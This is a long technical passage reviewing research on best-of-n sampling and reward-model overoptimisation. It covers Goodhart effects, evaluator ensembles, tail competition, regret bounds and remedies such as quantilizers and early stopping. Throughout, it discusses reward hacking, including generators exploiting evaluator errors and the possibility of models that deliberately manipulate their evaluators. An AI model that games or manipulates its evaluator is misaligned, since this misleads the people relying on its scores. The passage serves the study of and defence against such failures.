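Making the generator five times as large barely changed the shortfall between predicted and actual quality, while changing the evaluator had a clear effect. This supports the view that the evaluator governs the shortfall. The generator still matters to the user, because the larger generator's answers were better overall. A company that wants better answers can upgrade either component, but if it wants scores it can trust at large n, these results favor spending on the evaluator.

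The evidence is thin, however. The finding rests on only two generators, and leogao calls it "very preliminary". The comparison of the two gaps comes from runs in which the researchers trained the generator against the reward model, not from best-of-n. The gold reward was synthetic. These models were also too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, so the result doesn't show what a generator capable of that would do. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) nevertheless cites the finding to justify its choice of generator.

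A newer experiment suggests that the effect of generator size depends on the evaluator. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing generators of four sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the verdicts of 4-billion-parameter judges. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes supplied the gold ratings. When the judge gave its verdict immediately, larger generators earned higher gold ratings. When the judge reasoned first, the largest generator reached the highest peak but also declined first. Its gold rating peaked near training step 130, compared with step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter generator and around step 460, close to the end of the run, for the two smallest.

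Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger generators may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but they don't claim to have shown it. Their result doesn't directly contradict the earlier one, because they measured training in steps rather than KL divergence, and a larger model may change more per step. Still, their result makes it risky to assume that generator size never matters. These ratings, too, measure quality (here, of short stories) and not harm.

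### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four kinds of Goodhart's law in 2018, and Gao and colleagues use these to interpret α and β.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest person available is probably not the best player. In the simplest model, the proxy equals the gold reward X plus independent noise Z. If both follow normal distributions with mean zero, the expected gold reward of an output with proxy score x is

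x × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the noise has half the variance of the gold reward, two thirds of any increase in the proxy score is a real improvement in quality. The proxy score overstates the improvement, but a higher score still means a better answer on average, so this effect alone can't make quality fall.

Extremal Goodhart can make true quality fall as selection grows. It occurs when selection reaches outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training data. The reward model learns to favor length, and strong enough selection returns answers that are longer than readers want.

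Causal Goodhart involves a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, so length predicts quality, but padding an answer makes it longer without making it more informative. Gao and colleagues expect this to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a generator that actively manipulates the evaluator. Gao and colleagues believe their models couldn't do this, and they warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

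The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, while the gold score at first rises more slowly, with slope α. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between the two slopes to regressional Goodhart. They attribute β, and therefore the decline in the gold score, mostly to extremal Goodhart. On this reading, β is smaller for larger reward models because they handle unfamiliar outputs better.

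This is an interpretation of two fitted constants, and no experiment separated the causes. Noise that doesn't follow the assumed distributions could also bend the curve downwards. When a commenter on the forum post doubted that Goodhart effects separate so neatly, leogao replied that part of the regressional effect can be separated cleanly but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

The distinction between regressional and extremal error still matters for assigning fault. Regressional error occurs at every n and comes from the evaluator. Extremal error causes harm only when the search reaches unfamiliar outputs, so the choice of n is part of the cause.

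### How much selection the data can support

Gao and colleagues had a formula for the effect of KL divergence but no clean one for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. They find that the largest attainable gain grows like

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons the evaluator learned from and K is the KL divergence the system is allowed.

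Their mathematical model is simple. There is a large pool of possible answers whose gold rewards follow a normal distribution, and any given prompt makes a random fraction φ of the pool relevant. The generator knows nothing about the rewards. If we measure gains in standard deviations of the gold reward, no way of using the comparisons can gain more than

√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2φM)}).

The part with K is there because a system can't gain much if it stays close to a generator that chooses blindly. The part with M comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2φM are relevant to the prompt. Nothing is known about any other answer, so its expected reward is the average. At best, the system finds the top answer among those 2φM, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution is at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean.

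The limit holds no matter how one trains the evaluator. Aouad and colleagues also prove that well-chosen comparisons can achieve gains of the same order, even with noisy labels.

To test the prediction, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A 4-billion-parameter generator produced 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they found the n that gave the highest average gold reward and plotted that peak against M.

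A straight line in √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels were clean, and about 95% to 96% when noise flipped a third of them. Lines in M or √M fit much worse. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fits almost equally well (99.0% against 99.2%), too close to choose between the two. The researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the greater variety of prompts.

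In practice, the KL divergence should grow in line with log(φM). Since KL is roughly log n, ten times as many comparisons justify at most about ten times as many candidates. More data also brings steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%.

The theory helps much less in choosing a particular n. Suppose M = 300,000 and φ = 1%, where the value of φ is invented for illustration. The upper limit stops rising at a KL divergence of 8.7, or about 16,000 candidates. But the proof that suitable data can support the selection only extends to a KL divergence of about 2, or 20 candidates. The best setting could be anywhere in that range, and nobody knows φ for a real system. The experiment doesn't settle this either, because it tested the peak's height and not whether the rule predicts its location.

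The theory also doesn't explain why quality falls. An ideal evaluator would score each answer at its expected gold reward given the comparison data. The gold rewards of the answers it selected would match their scores on average, so drawing too many candidates would waste computation but wouldn't lower expected quality. A shortage of data therefore only limits the gain, and quality falls because evaluators give high scores to unfamiliar answers when the data don't justify them.

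### What a group of evaluators can and can't fix

One possible remedy for a single evaluator's mistakes is to combine the scores of several evaluators, which together are called an ensemble. In 2022, leogao guessed that ten small reward models would do much worse than one model ten times the size, at least if the ensemble were built naively.

The first systematic test was encouraging. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, and used a 7-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. They compared three ways of combining the scores:

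- taking the average
- taking the lowest score, so that an answer has to satisfy every member
- taking the average and subtracting a penalty for disagreement

"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" (Coste et al., 2023) tested three ways of combining scores from several reward models: taking the lowest score, taking the average, and taking the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. With the lowest score or the penalty, best-of-n sampling showed no overoptimization up to n = 12,500. Plain averaging worked as well when the reward models' training labels were clean, but when a quarter of the labels were wrong, true quality rose and then fell as n increased.

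Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They worked mainly with human preferences instead of synthetic ones and asked at which stage of training the members of an ensemble should differ. Most reward models start from a language model pretrained on a huge amount of text. The team pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each. The reward models had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary test data, but two with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 candidates was best.

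That disagreement helps with selection. On a summarization task, summaries selected by a single reward model beat those from the unaided generator 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately.

But all members of the ensemble shared some mistakes, such as favoring lists and longer summaries, so combining their scores did not correct them. After the team trained against an ensemble, summaries doubled in length, and about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human data. In that data, lists were no more common among the preferred answers than among the rejected ones.

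Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out the mathematics. Suppose there are J judges, the error of each has variance v, and the errors of two judges have an average correlation of ρ. The error of their average score then has variance

v × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/J].

Adding judges shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged. If ρ = 0.5, even infinitely many judges would only halve the variance. Selection then exploits the remaining error, and Afrin and Shihab prove that the amount it can exploit grows at most like √log n.

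In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. By the same formula, that implies a correlation of about 0.56, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 1.8 independent ones. The judges may be somewhat more independent than this suggests, because Afrin and Shihab had to measure errors against another learned judge, and they show that random mistakes in such a reference look exactly like errors that all the judges share.

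Another test used grade-school maths problems, whose answers can be checked exactly. With five judges instead of one, the share of problems for which a correct answer was selected rose by about 3 percentage points. More elaborate ways of weighting the judges showed no detectable improvement over a plain average. The average of all five picked a correct answer on 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32 candidates. The test measured only whether answers were correct, not whether they were harmful.

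Monteiro Paes and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a different way. As an ensemble of evaluators grows, the system's behavior converges to what it would be with a single evaluator that averages the members' judgments. That evaluator is perfect if the members' errors cancel out, but if the members share a bias, the system ends up optimizing for it.

Disagreement among an ensemble's judges is a natural warning sign, but it reflects only the errors they don't share. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores can reveal shared errors without further assumptions. If all the judges score candidate B two points too high, their scores are the same as if B really were two points better. Telling these two cases apart requires information from outside the ensemble, such as, for the drain question, a list of household chemicals that people shouldn't mix.

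## Why the highest-scoring mistakes decide the outcome at large n

Gao and colleagues' curves show that true quality eventually falls as n grows, but not which answers cause the fall. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) offers an explanation for problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Best-of-n returns a right answer exactly when the highest-scoring right candidate beats the highest-scoring wrong one. With a thousand candidates, an evaluator can rank 999 of them perfectly and still fail because it gives one wrong answer the highest score.

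### Generation, then selection

Yano and colleagues divide the process into two phases. In the generation phase, each candidate is right with probability p, so n draws produce about np right answers. In the selection phase, the evaluator picks a right answer with some probability A(k) that depends on the number k of right candidates. The accuracy of the whole system is

S(n) = Σₖ (n choose k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ A(k).

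With p = 5% and n = 1,000, the number of right candidates is usually between 36 and 64. So as long as A(k) doesn't change abruptly in that range, S(n) is close to A(50). The candidates almost certainly include a right answer, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the evaluator selects one.

The role of n becomes clearer if we ask how likely the winner is to be right, given its score s. Let f_right and f_wrong be the densities of the scores that right and wrong answers receive. Then

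odds that the winner is right = p/(1 − p) × f_right(s)/f_wrong(s).

This is the odds rule for filters again, with a ratio of densities in place of the ratio of acceptance rates. The number of candidates doesn't appear in the rule, and drawing more of them only raises the winner's score. Accuracy therefore improves with more candidates while higher scores are stronger evidence of a right answer, and declines once higher scores become weaker evidence.

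### Four patterns

A second draw makes a difference only when one candidate is right and the other is wrong. Accuracy therefore rises at first if the evaluator scores the right answer higher in more than half of such pairs. Yano and colleagues use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to prove that for very large n, accuracy depends on the upper tails of the score distributions of right and wrong answers. Accuracy tends to 100% if right answers dominate the highest scores and to zero if wrong answers do.

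The two conditions are independent, so there are four possible patterns. If the scores of right and wrong answers are both normally distributed, the means determine how accuracy first changes as n increases, and the spreads determine where it ends up when n is large.

| Accuracy as n grows | Higher mean score | Wider spread of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | Right answers | Right answers |
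| Rises, then falls | Right answers | Wrong answers |
| Falls, then rises | Wrong answers | Right answers |
| Falls steadily | Wrong answers | Wrong answers |

If the spreads are equal, the group with the higher mean wins as n grows. If the two distributions are identical, selection is no better than random, and accuracy stays at p for every n.

Yano and colleagues tested which pattern real evaluators produce, using 2,878 pairs of a problem and a generator, with 10,000 answers for each pair. The problems covered maths, formal proofs and programming contests. Six reward models, all near the top of a standard benchmark, scored the answers. Right answers usually had the higher mean score, but wrong answers often had the wider spread, a combination that makes accuracy rise and then fall as n grows. In about 11% of cases, wrong answers had the higher mean. These figures concern wrong answers,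 not harmful ones.

Even when the failure rate approaches zero as n grows, an imperfect evaluator makes it fall slowly. With a perfect evaluator, the failure rate falls exponentially, roughly as e^(−np). With normally distributed scores, it falls only as a power of n. If right and wrong answers have the same mean score, but the standard deviation is 20% larger for right answers, the failure rate falls approximately as n^(−0.44), so sampling a hundred times as many candidates reduces it by a factor of about eight.

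### The crossover

The highest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). Write μ_c and σ_c for the scores of right answers, and μ_w and σ_w for those of wrong answers. If right answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the wider spread, the two maxima are equal near

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

For a mean gap of 1, n* is about 7 if the spread difference is 0.5 and about 268,000 if it is 0.2. n* is so sensitive because the formula squares the ratio of the two differences and then exponentiates it.

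The formula omits the generator's success rate p. A more exact version would replace n with the number of right candidates, np, and the number of wrong ones, n(1 − p), but the maxima depend only on the logarithms of these numbers. Multiplying p by ten adds 2.3 to log(np). Yano and colleagues left out the correction because it barely affected the accuracy of their stopping method.

The value of p still matters to users. The table gives the accuracy of best-of-n for two generators when scores for right answers have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and scores for wrong answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5.

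| n | Accuracy if p = 50% | Accuracy if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 65% | 9% |
| 30 | 56% | 7% |
| 100 | 45% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 1% |

Both generators do best with about five to seven draws. Changing the success rate p multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the same constant at every score, so a winner is most likely to be right at a score of 1.8 in both cases. The success rate therefore has little effect on the number of draws at which accuracy starts to fall. It has a large effect on how often the user gets a right answer, since the better generator is far more accurate at every n in the table.

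The crossover is also a poor guide to the best n. Yano and colleagues describe n* as the scale at which the best wrong answer catches up, not as the exact optimum, although it matched the observed peak well in their simulations. The crossover and the peak can be far apart. If the spread difference is 0.2 and half the candidates are right, accuracy peaks at about 78% near n = 100 and has dropped to 62% by the crossover at n = 268,000.

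### Whose tail is it?

The evaluator seems responsible for this, since it assigns the scores, and there is some direct evidence for that. The six reward models scored the same answers, but the wider spread of scores among wrong answers was largely absent for one of them, so changing the evaluator alone changed the pattern.

But σ_w is the spread of scores over one generator's wrong answers, and a different generator would write different ones. Iyengar's test suites, for example, accepted far more of GPT-4o's wrong programs than of Vicuna-7B's. Suppose a company retrains its household assistant so that it still makes mistakes about drains but no longer writes long, tidy recipes with vinegar in them. Its success rate might hardly change, but the mistakes that the evaluator overrates most would be gone. The limit therefore still depends on the kinds of mistakes the generator makes, even though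 it doesn't depend on the generator's success rate.

### A formal definition of reward hacking

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines the rise and fall in true reward, which it calls inference-time reward hacking, for any selection method with an adjustable strength θ, such as n in best-of-n. Raising θ must increase both the average proxy reward and the KL divergence from the generator. Reward hacking occurs if every setting above some threshold θ† gives a lower average true reward than θ† itself.

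They call the largest such θ† the hacking threshold, but they must mean the smallest. If true reward keeps falling after its peak, every setting past the peak also meets the condition, so the peak is the smallest setting that does.

Under this definition, a system can hack its reward and still be better than the generator alone. At n = 30 in the table above, accuracy is past its peak but higher than with a single draw. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition requires the result to be worse than the generator's own behavior, so it would not count the system as reward hacking until n reaches a value between 30 and 100.

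Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, average true reward either moves in one direction as n increases or has exactly one turning point. This is too general. Suppose the good answers are those in the bottom half of the proxy's ranking and those between its 90th and 99th percentiles. Best-of-n then returns a good answer with probability 0.5ⁿ + 0.99ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ. This is 59% at n = 1, 37% at n = 3, 71% at n = 25 and 37% at n = 100, so there are two turning points. A single peak follows if true quality first rises and then falls as the proxy score increases. That may be common, but it is an assumption about the evaluator.

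### Heavy-tailed errors

When the noise is independent and normally distributed, as in regressional Goodhart, a higher score still means a better answer on average. This is not true when the noise is heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution.

Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the error exceeds z with probability 1/z³ for any z above 1. A score of 10 could come from an answer ten standard deviations better than average, which happens about once in 10²³ draws. It could also come from an error of about 10, which happens about once in a thousand draws. Answers that score 10 are on average only about 0.4 standard deviations better than a random draw, and answers that score 100 are only about 0.04 better. As n grows, the quality of the selected answer rises at first and then falls back to the generator's average.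 It falls below that average only if errors tend to be larger for bad answers, in which case wrong answers dominate the upper tail.

Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso named this problem catastrophic Goodhart in 2024. As Yano and colleagues summarize the argument, limiting the KL divergence can't eliminate the problem. With the same error distribution, for example, scores above a million have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸. A system that moves 0.1% of its probability onto such outputs raises its average proxy reward by at least 1,000, while true quality hardly changes. Its KL divergence is only 0.03, compared with up to 0.64 for best-of-four.

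Best-of-n can't easily make a very rare output likely, because it multiplies the probability of an output by at most n. An output with a probability of around 10⁻¹⁵ would need about 10¹⁵ draws. The danger is greater for methods that retrain the generator to produce high-scoring outputs.

However, Yano and colleagues show that accuracy still tends to 100% with heavy-tailed scores if the right answers have the heavier tail. So one has to know which answers get an evaluator's occasional huge scores, not just that such scores occur.

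### Bounds with a term for each component

The Gaussian example assumes a particular distribution of scores. Other researchers assume only that the evaluator is accurate on average and ask how badly best-of-n can do. They measure regret, which is how far a system falls short of a better one, such as an expert or an ideal selector with access to the true reward.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use the average true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their ε is the evaluator's root-mean-square error over the generator's outputs. They measure coverage with the coefficient

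C = average of π*(y)/π(y) over the comparison system's outputs y,

where π* is the comparison system's distribution and π is the generator's. If the comparison system returns only good answers, in the same proportions as the generator writes them, and 1% of the generator's answers are good, then C = 100. A larger C means worse coverage.

Sriraman and Block use the win rate instead, which is how often a returned output beats a random draw from the generator. Their error ε_p is the rate of pairwise disagreement described earlier. For coverage they use

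E_M = average of max{0, π*(y)/π(y) − M} over the generator's outputs y.

E_M is the part of the comparison system's probability that cannot be matched if no output's probability may rise by more than a factor of M. In the example with 1% good answers, E_M is 0.5 when M is 50 and zero when M is 100 or more.

The regret of best-of-n is at most a constant times the sum of the two terms in each row:

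| Analysis | Generator's term | Evaluator's term |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | C log(1/ε)/n | √n × ε |
| Sriraman and Block | E_M with M = n/log(1/ε_p) | n × ε_p × log(1/ε_p) |

In both rows, the generator's term shrinks with n and the evaluator's term grows. The first row has a √n because best-of-n can raise any output's probability by at most a factor of n. If the mean squared error is ε² over the generator's outputs, it can therefore be as high as nε² over the selected ones, and the square root of that is √n × ε.

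Both errors depend on what the generator writes, but the bounds suggest different fixes. If good answers are rare, a more accurate evaluator barely changes the generator's term. If the evaluator often misjudges typical outputs, a generator with better coverage helps mainly because a smaller n is then enough.

### Is best-of-n optimal when n is well chosen?

Huang and colleagues say best-of-n is not optimal in general. The n that balances the two terms in their regret bound grows like (C/ε)^(2/3), and the bound is then about (Cε²)^(1/3), ignoring logarithms. They also prove that no method can get regret below √C × ε/4 in the worst case. If the evaluator's error ε falls by a factor of 1,000, the best-of-n bound falls by a factor of only 100, while the limit for all methods falls by 1,000. They construct cases in which best-of-n does as badly as its bound for every n.

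Sriraman and Block reach the opposite conclusion. They show that every method has some case in which its regret is at least about Mε_p + E_M, for the best possible M. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor, so more elaborate methods can't do much better in the worst case.

Both results are correct because they concern different quantities. According to Sriraman and Block, lower bounds like those for average reward rely on a few rare outputs with high reward, and these hardly affect which output wins a typical comparison. They argue that the win rate is the better measure because reward models are trained on comparisons and the scale of their scores is arbitrary. Doubling every score, for example, changes the squared error but not which candidate best-of-n returns.

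This is a good argument for ordinary quality, but the win rate is a poor measure of rare catastrophes. In the drain example, the plumber suggestion and the bleach-and-vinegar recipe both lose to candidate A, so the win rate counts each as one loss, whereas average reward accounts for the size of each loss.

If answers are either right or wrong, the disagreement mostly disappears. A second theorem by Huang and colleagues replaces C with the largest value of π*(y)/π(y) over all outputs. Under this stricter measure of coverage, the generator's term shrinks exponentially and well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal. The two measures are equal for right-or-wrong answers when the comparison system picks evenly among the right ones, as in the example where C = 100.

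All of these results assume a well-chosen n. The best n depends on the evaluator's error and the generator's coverage for a given prompt, and in practice nobody knows either.

### Staying close to the generator

If the problem comes from raising the probability of a few overrated outputs, one remedy is to limit how far any output's probability can rise. There are several ways to do this.

**Soft best-of-n** picks candidate i with probability proportional to exp(λ × scoreᵢ). At λ = 0 it picks at random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n.

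**Inference-time pessimism**, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, multiplies the generator's probability for each output by

max{0, (score − λ)/β},

where λ is now a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to one. The system estimates the cutoff from n candidates. It then goes through the candidates, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. The setting β limits how large a weight can get, so drawing more candidates doesn't make the selection more extreme.

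**Top-quantile selection**, from Sriraman and Block, draws n candidates and returns a random one from the highest-scoring n/M. With n = 1,000 and M = 10, it picks at random from the top 100. This quantilizer raises the probability of any output by at most a factor of M. If the generator writes something harmful once in a thousand draws, the system returns something harmful at most 1% of the time, regardless of the evaluator or the size of n.

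Suppose the generator can write only the four drain candidates. Ordinary best-of-four returns the bleach-and-vinegar recipe every time. Soft best-of-n with λ = 1 returns it 50% of the time, pessimism with β = 1 returns it 48%, and a random pick from the top two returns it 50%. The other three methods reduce the harm by relying more on the generator, so they help little if the generator is dangerous. None of them corrects the evaluator, which still scores the recipe highest.

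In theory, pessimism with the right β reaches the limit of about √C × ε that no method can beat in the worst case, and its guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows. Top-quantile selection has a similar guarantee for the win rate, with a bound of Mε_p + E_M + 1/n. Sriraman and Block also prove that pessimism can be arbitrarily worse than their method when the win rate is the goal.

In experiments, pessimism's advantage over ordinary best-of-n depended on how bad the evaluator was. Huang and colleagues compared the two methods at n = 8,192 on grade-school maths problems, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini as the generator. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n made accuracy 5.6% lower than the generator's, while pessimism made it 0.9% higher. With the two largest reward models, the methods were about equal. The comparison somewhat favors pessimism, because the team picked the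 best β for it but left n fixed for best-of-n. The tests scored answers as right or wrong, and for such scoring the theory predicts little difference between pessimism and well-tuned best-of-n.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) tested soft best-of-n on prompts from a dataset designed to expose safety weaknesses. A 1-billion-parameter model generated the answers, and a language-model judge supplied the true reward. When the reward model was weak, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and softer selection reduced the decline. This experiment comes closer to measuring harm than the maths tests do, but it used the judge's scores rather than counting harmful answers.

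Their theory also separates two kinds of coverage. One depends on how much probability the generator gives to the best outputs by the true reward, and the other on how much it gives to the outputs the evaluator scores highest. For ordinary best-of-n, their bound on regret doesn't grow with n, unlike the one from Huang and colleagues. But it uses the evaluator's largest error on any output instead of an average, so a single badly overrated output can make the bound useless. Softening the selection replaces the largest error with an average that gives extra weight to large errors, but it also adds a term to the bound for not fully pursuing the highest scores.

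### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Limits on probability treat rare good outputs the same as rare bad ones. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) instead lowers the scores of individual answers that look different from the evaluator's usual inputs. Its method, called caution, trains a small network on ordinary answers from the generator to predict the reward model's internal features. The prediction error is small for answers like those in the training data and larger for unusual ones. Caution subtracts a multiple of this error from the score and then runs best-of-n as usual.

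They trained the small network only on grade-school maths and tested it on harder maths (MATH-500) and on a mixed set of difficult reasoning problems (BigBench-Hard). A 3-billion-parameter Llama model generated up to 512 candidates. The table shows the percentage of right answers at n = 512, with the highest percentage at any n in parentheses.

| Problems | Score alone | Score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
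|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 71.5 (79.3) | 81.1 (82.6) | 80.3 (81.3) |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 (11.5) | 10.1 (12.3) | 11.9 (13.6) |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 (17.3) | 11.0 (18.5) | 22.1 (22.9) |

On grade-school maths, caution almost removes the decline and raises the peak. On the two harder sets, the system does best when it picks the most familiar-looking answer and ignores the evaluator's score. Since the generator is the same throughout, this is strong evidence that the evaluator's scores were lowering performance on those two sets.

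In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution to a laundry problem first out of 1,000, but with the penalty it fell to 996th. In another, a short, correct solution rose from 976th to first. Only the correct solution followed the required answer format, so some of the improvement may come from favoring answers in that format.

The penalty works only if it uses the reward model's own features. When Yu and colleagues used features from a random network instead, accuracy at n = 512 never rose above 75%. Larger predictor networks predicted the features more accurately but were worse at detecting unusual answers, because they could also predict the features of answers unlike any in their training data.

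Caution can't help with mistakes that are typical of the generator. If the generator often recommends mixing vinegar with bleach, the small network learns to treat that advice as familiar, so the penalty stays low. Yu and colleagues expect the method to carry over to safety, but they tested it only on reasoning problems.

### Knowing when to stop

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer candidates, and the difficulty is knowing how many. Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, which takes a sample of outputs with both proxy and true rewards and calculates the setting at which average true reward stops rising. For best-of-n, with u as an output's position in the proxy ranking (from 0 to 1) and r(u) as its true reward, this is the n that solves

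∫₀¹ r(u)(1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

In one test, the proxy equaled the true reward except among the top 5% of answers, where the relationship was reversed. From about n = 50, well-tuned soft best-of-n earned roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. Another test used small reward models trained on the choices of a larger one, as Gao and colleagues had done, and some settings avoided the decline in true reward. When the proxy was always at odds with the true reward, the best setting was to ignore the proxy and sample from the generator.

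HedgeTune needs true rewards for calibration, from a better judge or a more expensive model. Collecting them is practical if the same setting works for many prompts, but the calibration sample has to include the rare outputs that cause problems at large n. If true reward has several turning points, as in the counterexample above, the calculation can also stop at the wrong one.

Yano and colleagues try to decide when to stop sampling without using true rewards. As the scores come in, their method fits two overlapping normal distributions to them and assumes that the one with the higher mean consists of right answers. If the lower one has the wider spread, the method estimates n* and stops once it has made that many draws. It never stops before 32 draws, because the theory is unreliable for small n. With a reward model that was especially prone to the problem, early stopping improved accuracy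 and saved computation on the datasets where accuracy eventually fell, but brought no improvement where accuracy kept rising.

The method is vulnerable because it relies on the evaluator to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the 11% of cases where wrong answers had the higher mean score, the labels are reversed. If wrong answers also have the wider spread, the rule never triggers and accuracy keeps falling. If right answers have the wider spread, the rule can stop the search just before accuracy would recover. Even when the labels are correct, the method may stop much too late, because n* can lie far beyond the peak.

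## Experiments that vary the strength of the generator and the verifier

Nobody can calculate the bounds on best-of-n for a real prompt, so a more practical approach is to pair different generators with different evaluators and count how often each pair gets the right answer. Nearly all such experiments use problems with an answer key, so they measure errors rather than harm. Researchers usually call an evaluator that judges correctness a verifier.

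### Measuring the gap

Suppose a system draws k candidates for each problem in a test set. Pass@k is the share of problems with at least one right candidate, and the success rate is the share for which the system returns a right one. The generator-verifier gap is

pass@k − success rate.

A perfect verifier has a gap of zero. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) drew 100 answers to each question from Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized open model, and compared ways of choosing among them. The table shows the percentage of right answers on competition maths (MATH500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), and the average across these and two sets of exam questions.

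| How the system chooses | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the first answer | 78.0 | 42.9 | 68.4 |
| Takes the most common answer | 83.0 | 47.4 | 72.2 |
| Uses one highly ranked reward model | 78.2 | 49.7 | 72.7 |
| Uses a perfect verifier (pass@100) | 98.6 | 81.0 | 91.9 |

The reward model left an average gap of 19.2 percentage points. On MATH500 it failed on 21.8% of the problems, but only 1.4% of the problems had no correct candidate, so about 94% of the failures were selection errors. On GPQA Diamond, selection errors made up about 62% of the failures.

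Pass@k can overstate the generator's ability, so this way of dividing the blame is less clean than it looks. GPQA questions are multiple choice with four options, and a model guessing at random would almost certainly pick the right one at least once in 100 tries. The verifier would then have to identify the correct answer without help from the generator, so it seems odd to attribute a failure to the verifier alone.

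### A bigger generator or a bigger verifier?

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early version of this comparison in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They collected 8,500 grade-school maths problems, now known as GSM8K, and trained a generator on them. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and they trained a second model, the verifier, to predict which solutions reached the right final answer. At test time, using the verifier to choose among 100 candidate solutions improved accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

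When Cobbe and colleagues varied the sizes of the generator and the verifier separately, a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse rules of thumb instead of checking the solution, in which case extra size would help it less.

They also found that training the generator for longer improved its single guesses but soon reduced the number of problems with a right answer among 100 guesses, because the model became overconfident and its solutions less varied. They therefore stopped training after two passes through the data. Which of two generators is stronger can depend on how many candidates the system draws, even before a verifier chooses among them. With their 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates and then fell, which they attributed to wrong solutions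 that the verifier scored highly.

Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) found that enlarging the verifier helped more than enlarging the generator, the opposite of OpenAI's result on the same problems. Increasing the generator from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters raised accuracy by 5.1%, while the same increase in the verifier raised it by 7.2%. The difference is modest, the models were far smaller than OpenAI's, and the generators learned from synthetic problems with solutions written by GPT-3.5. Still, the two results together make it doubtful that there is a general rule about which component to enlarge.

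### The ceiling on resampling

If a verifier only accepts or rejects, a system can keep sampling until an answer passes. The odds rule implies that extra attempts don't change the share of passing answers that are right, so the system's accuracy can't exceed that share.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks. Each task had a few unit tests, which served as the verifier, and a much larger hidden set of tests, which determined whether a program was correct. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. An incorrect program converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed the unit tests because they contained only whole numbers.

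Weaker models had lower ceilings on the accuracy they could reach through repeated attempts, and their programs that passed the tests were more often wrong. The ceiling rose roughly linearly with a model's accuracy on a single attempt. For many of the weaker models, even unlimited attempts would not match the accuracy of one attempt by GPT-4o. The verifier was the same for every model, so the differences between their ceilings came from the generator. But most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would also have raised the ceilings.

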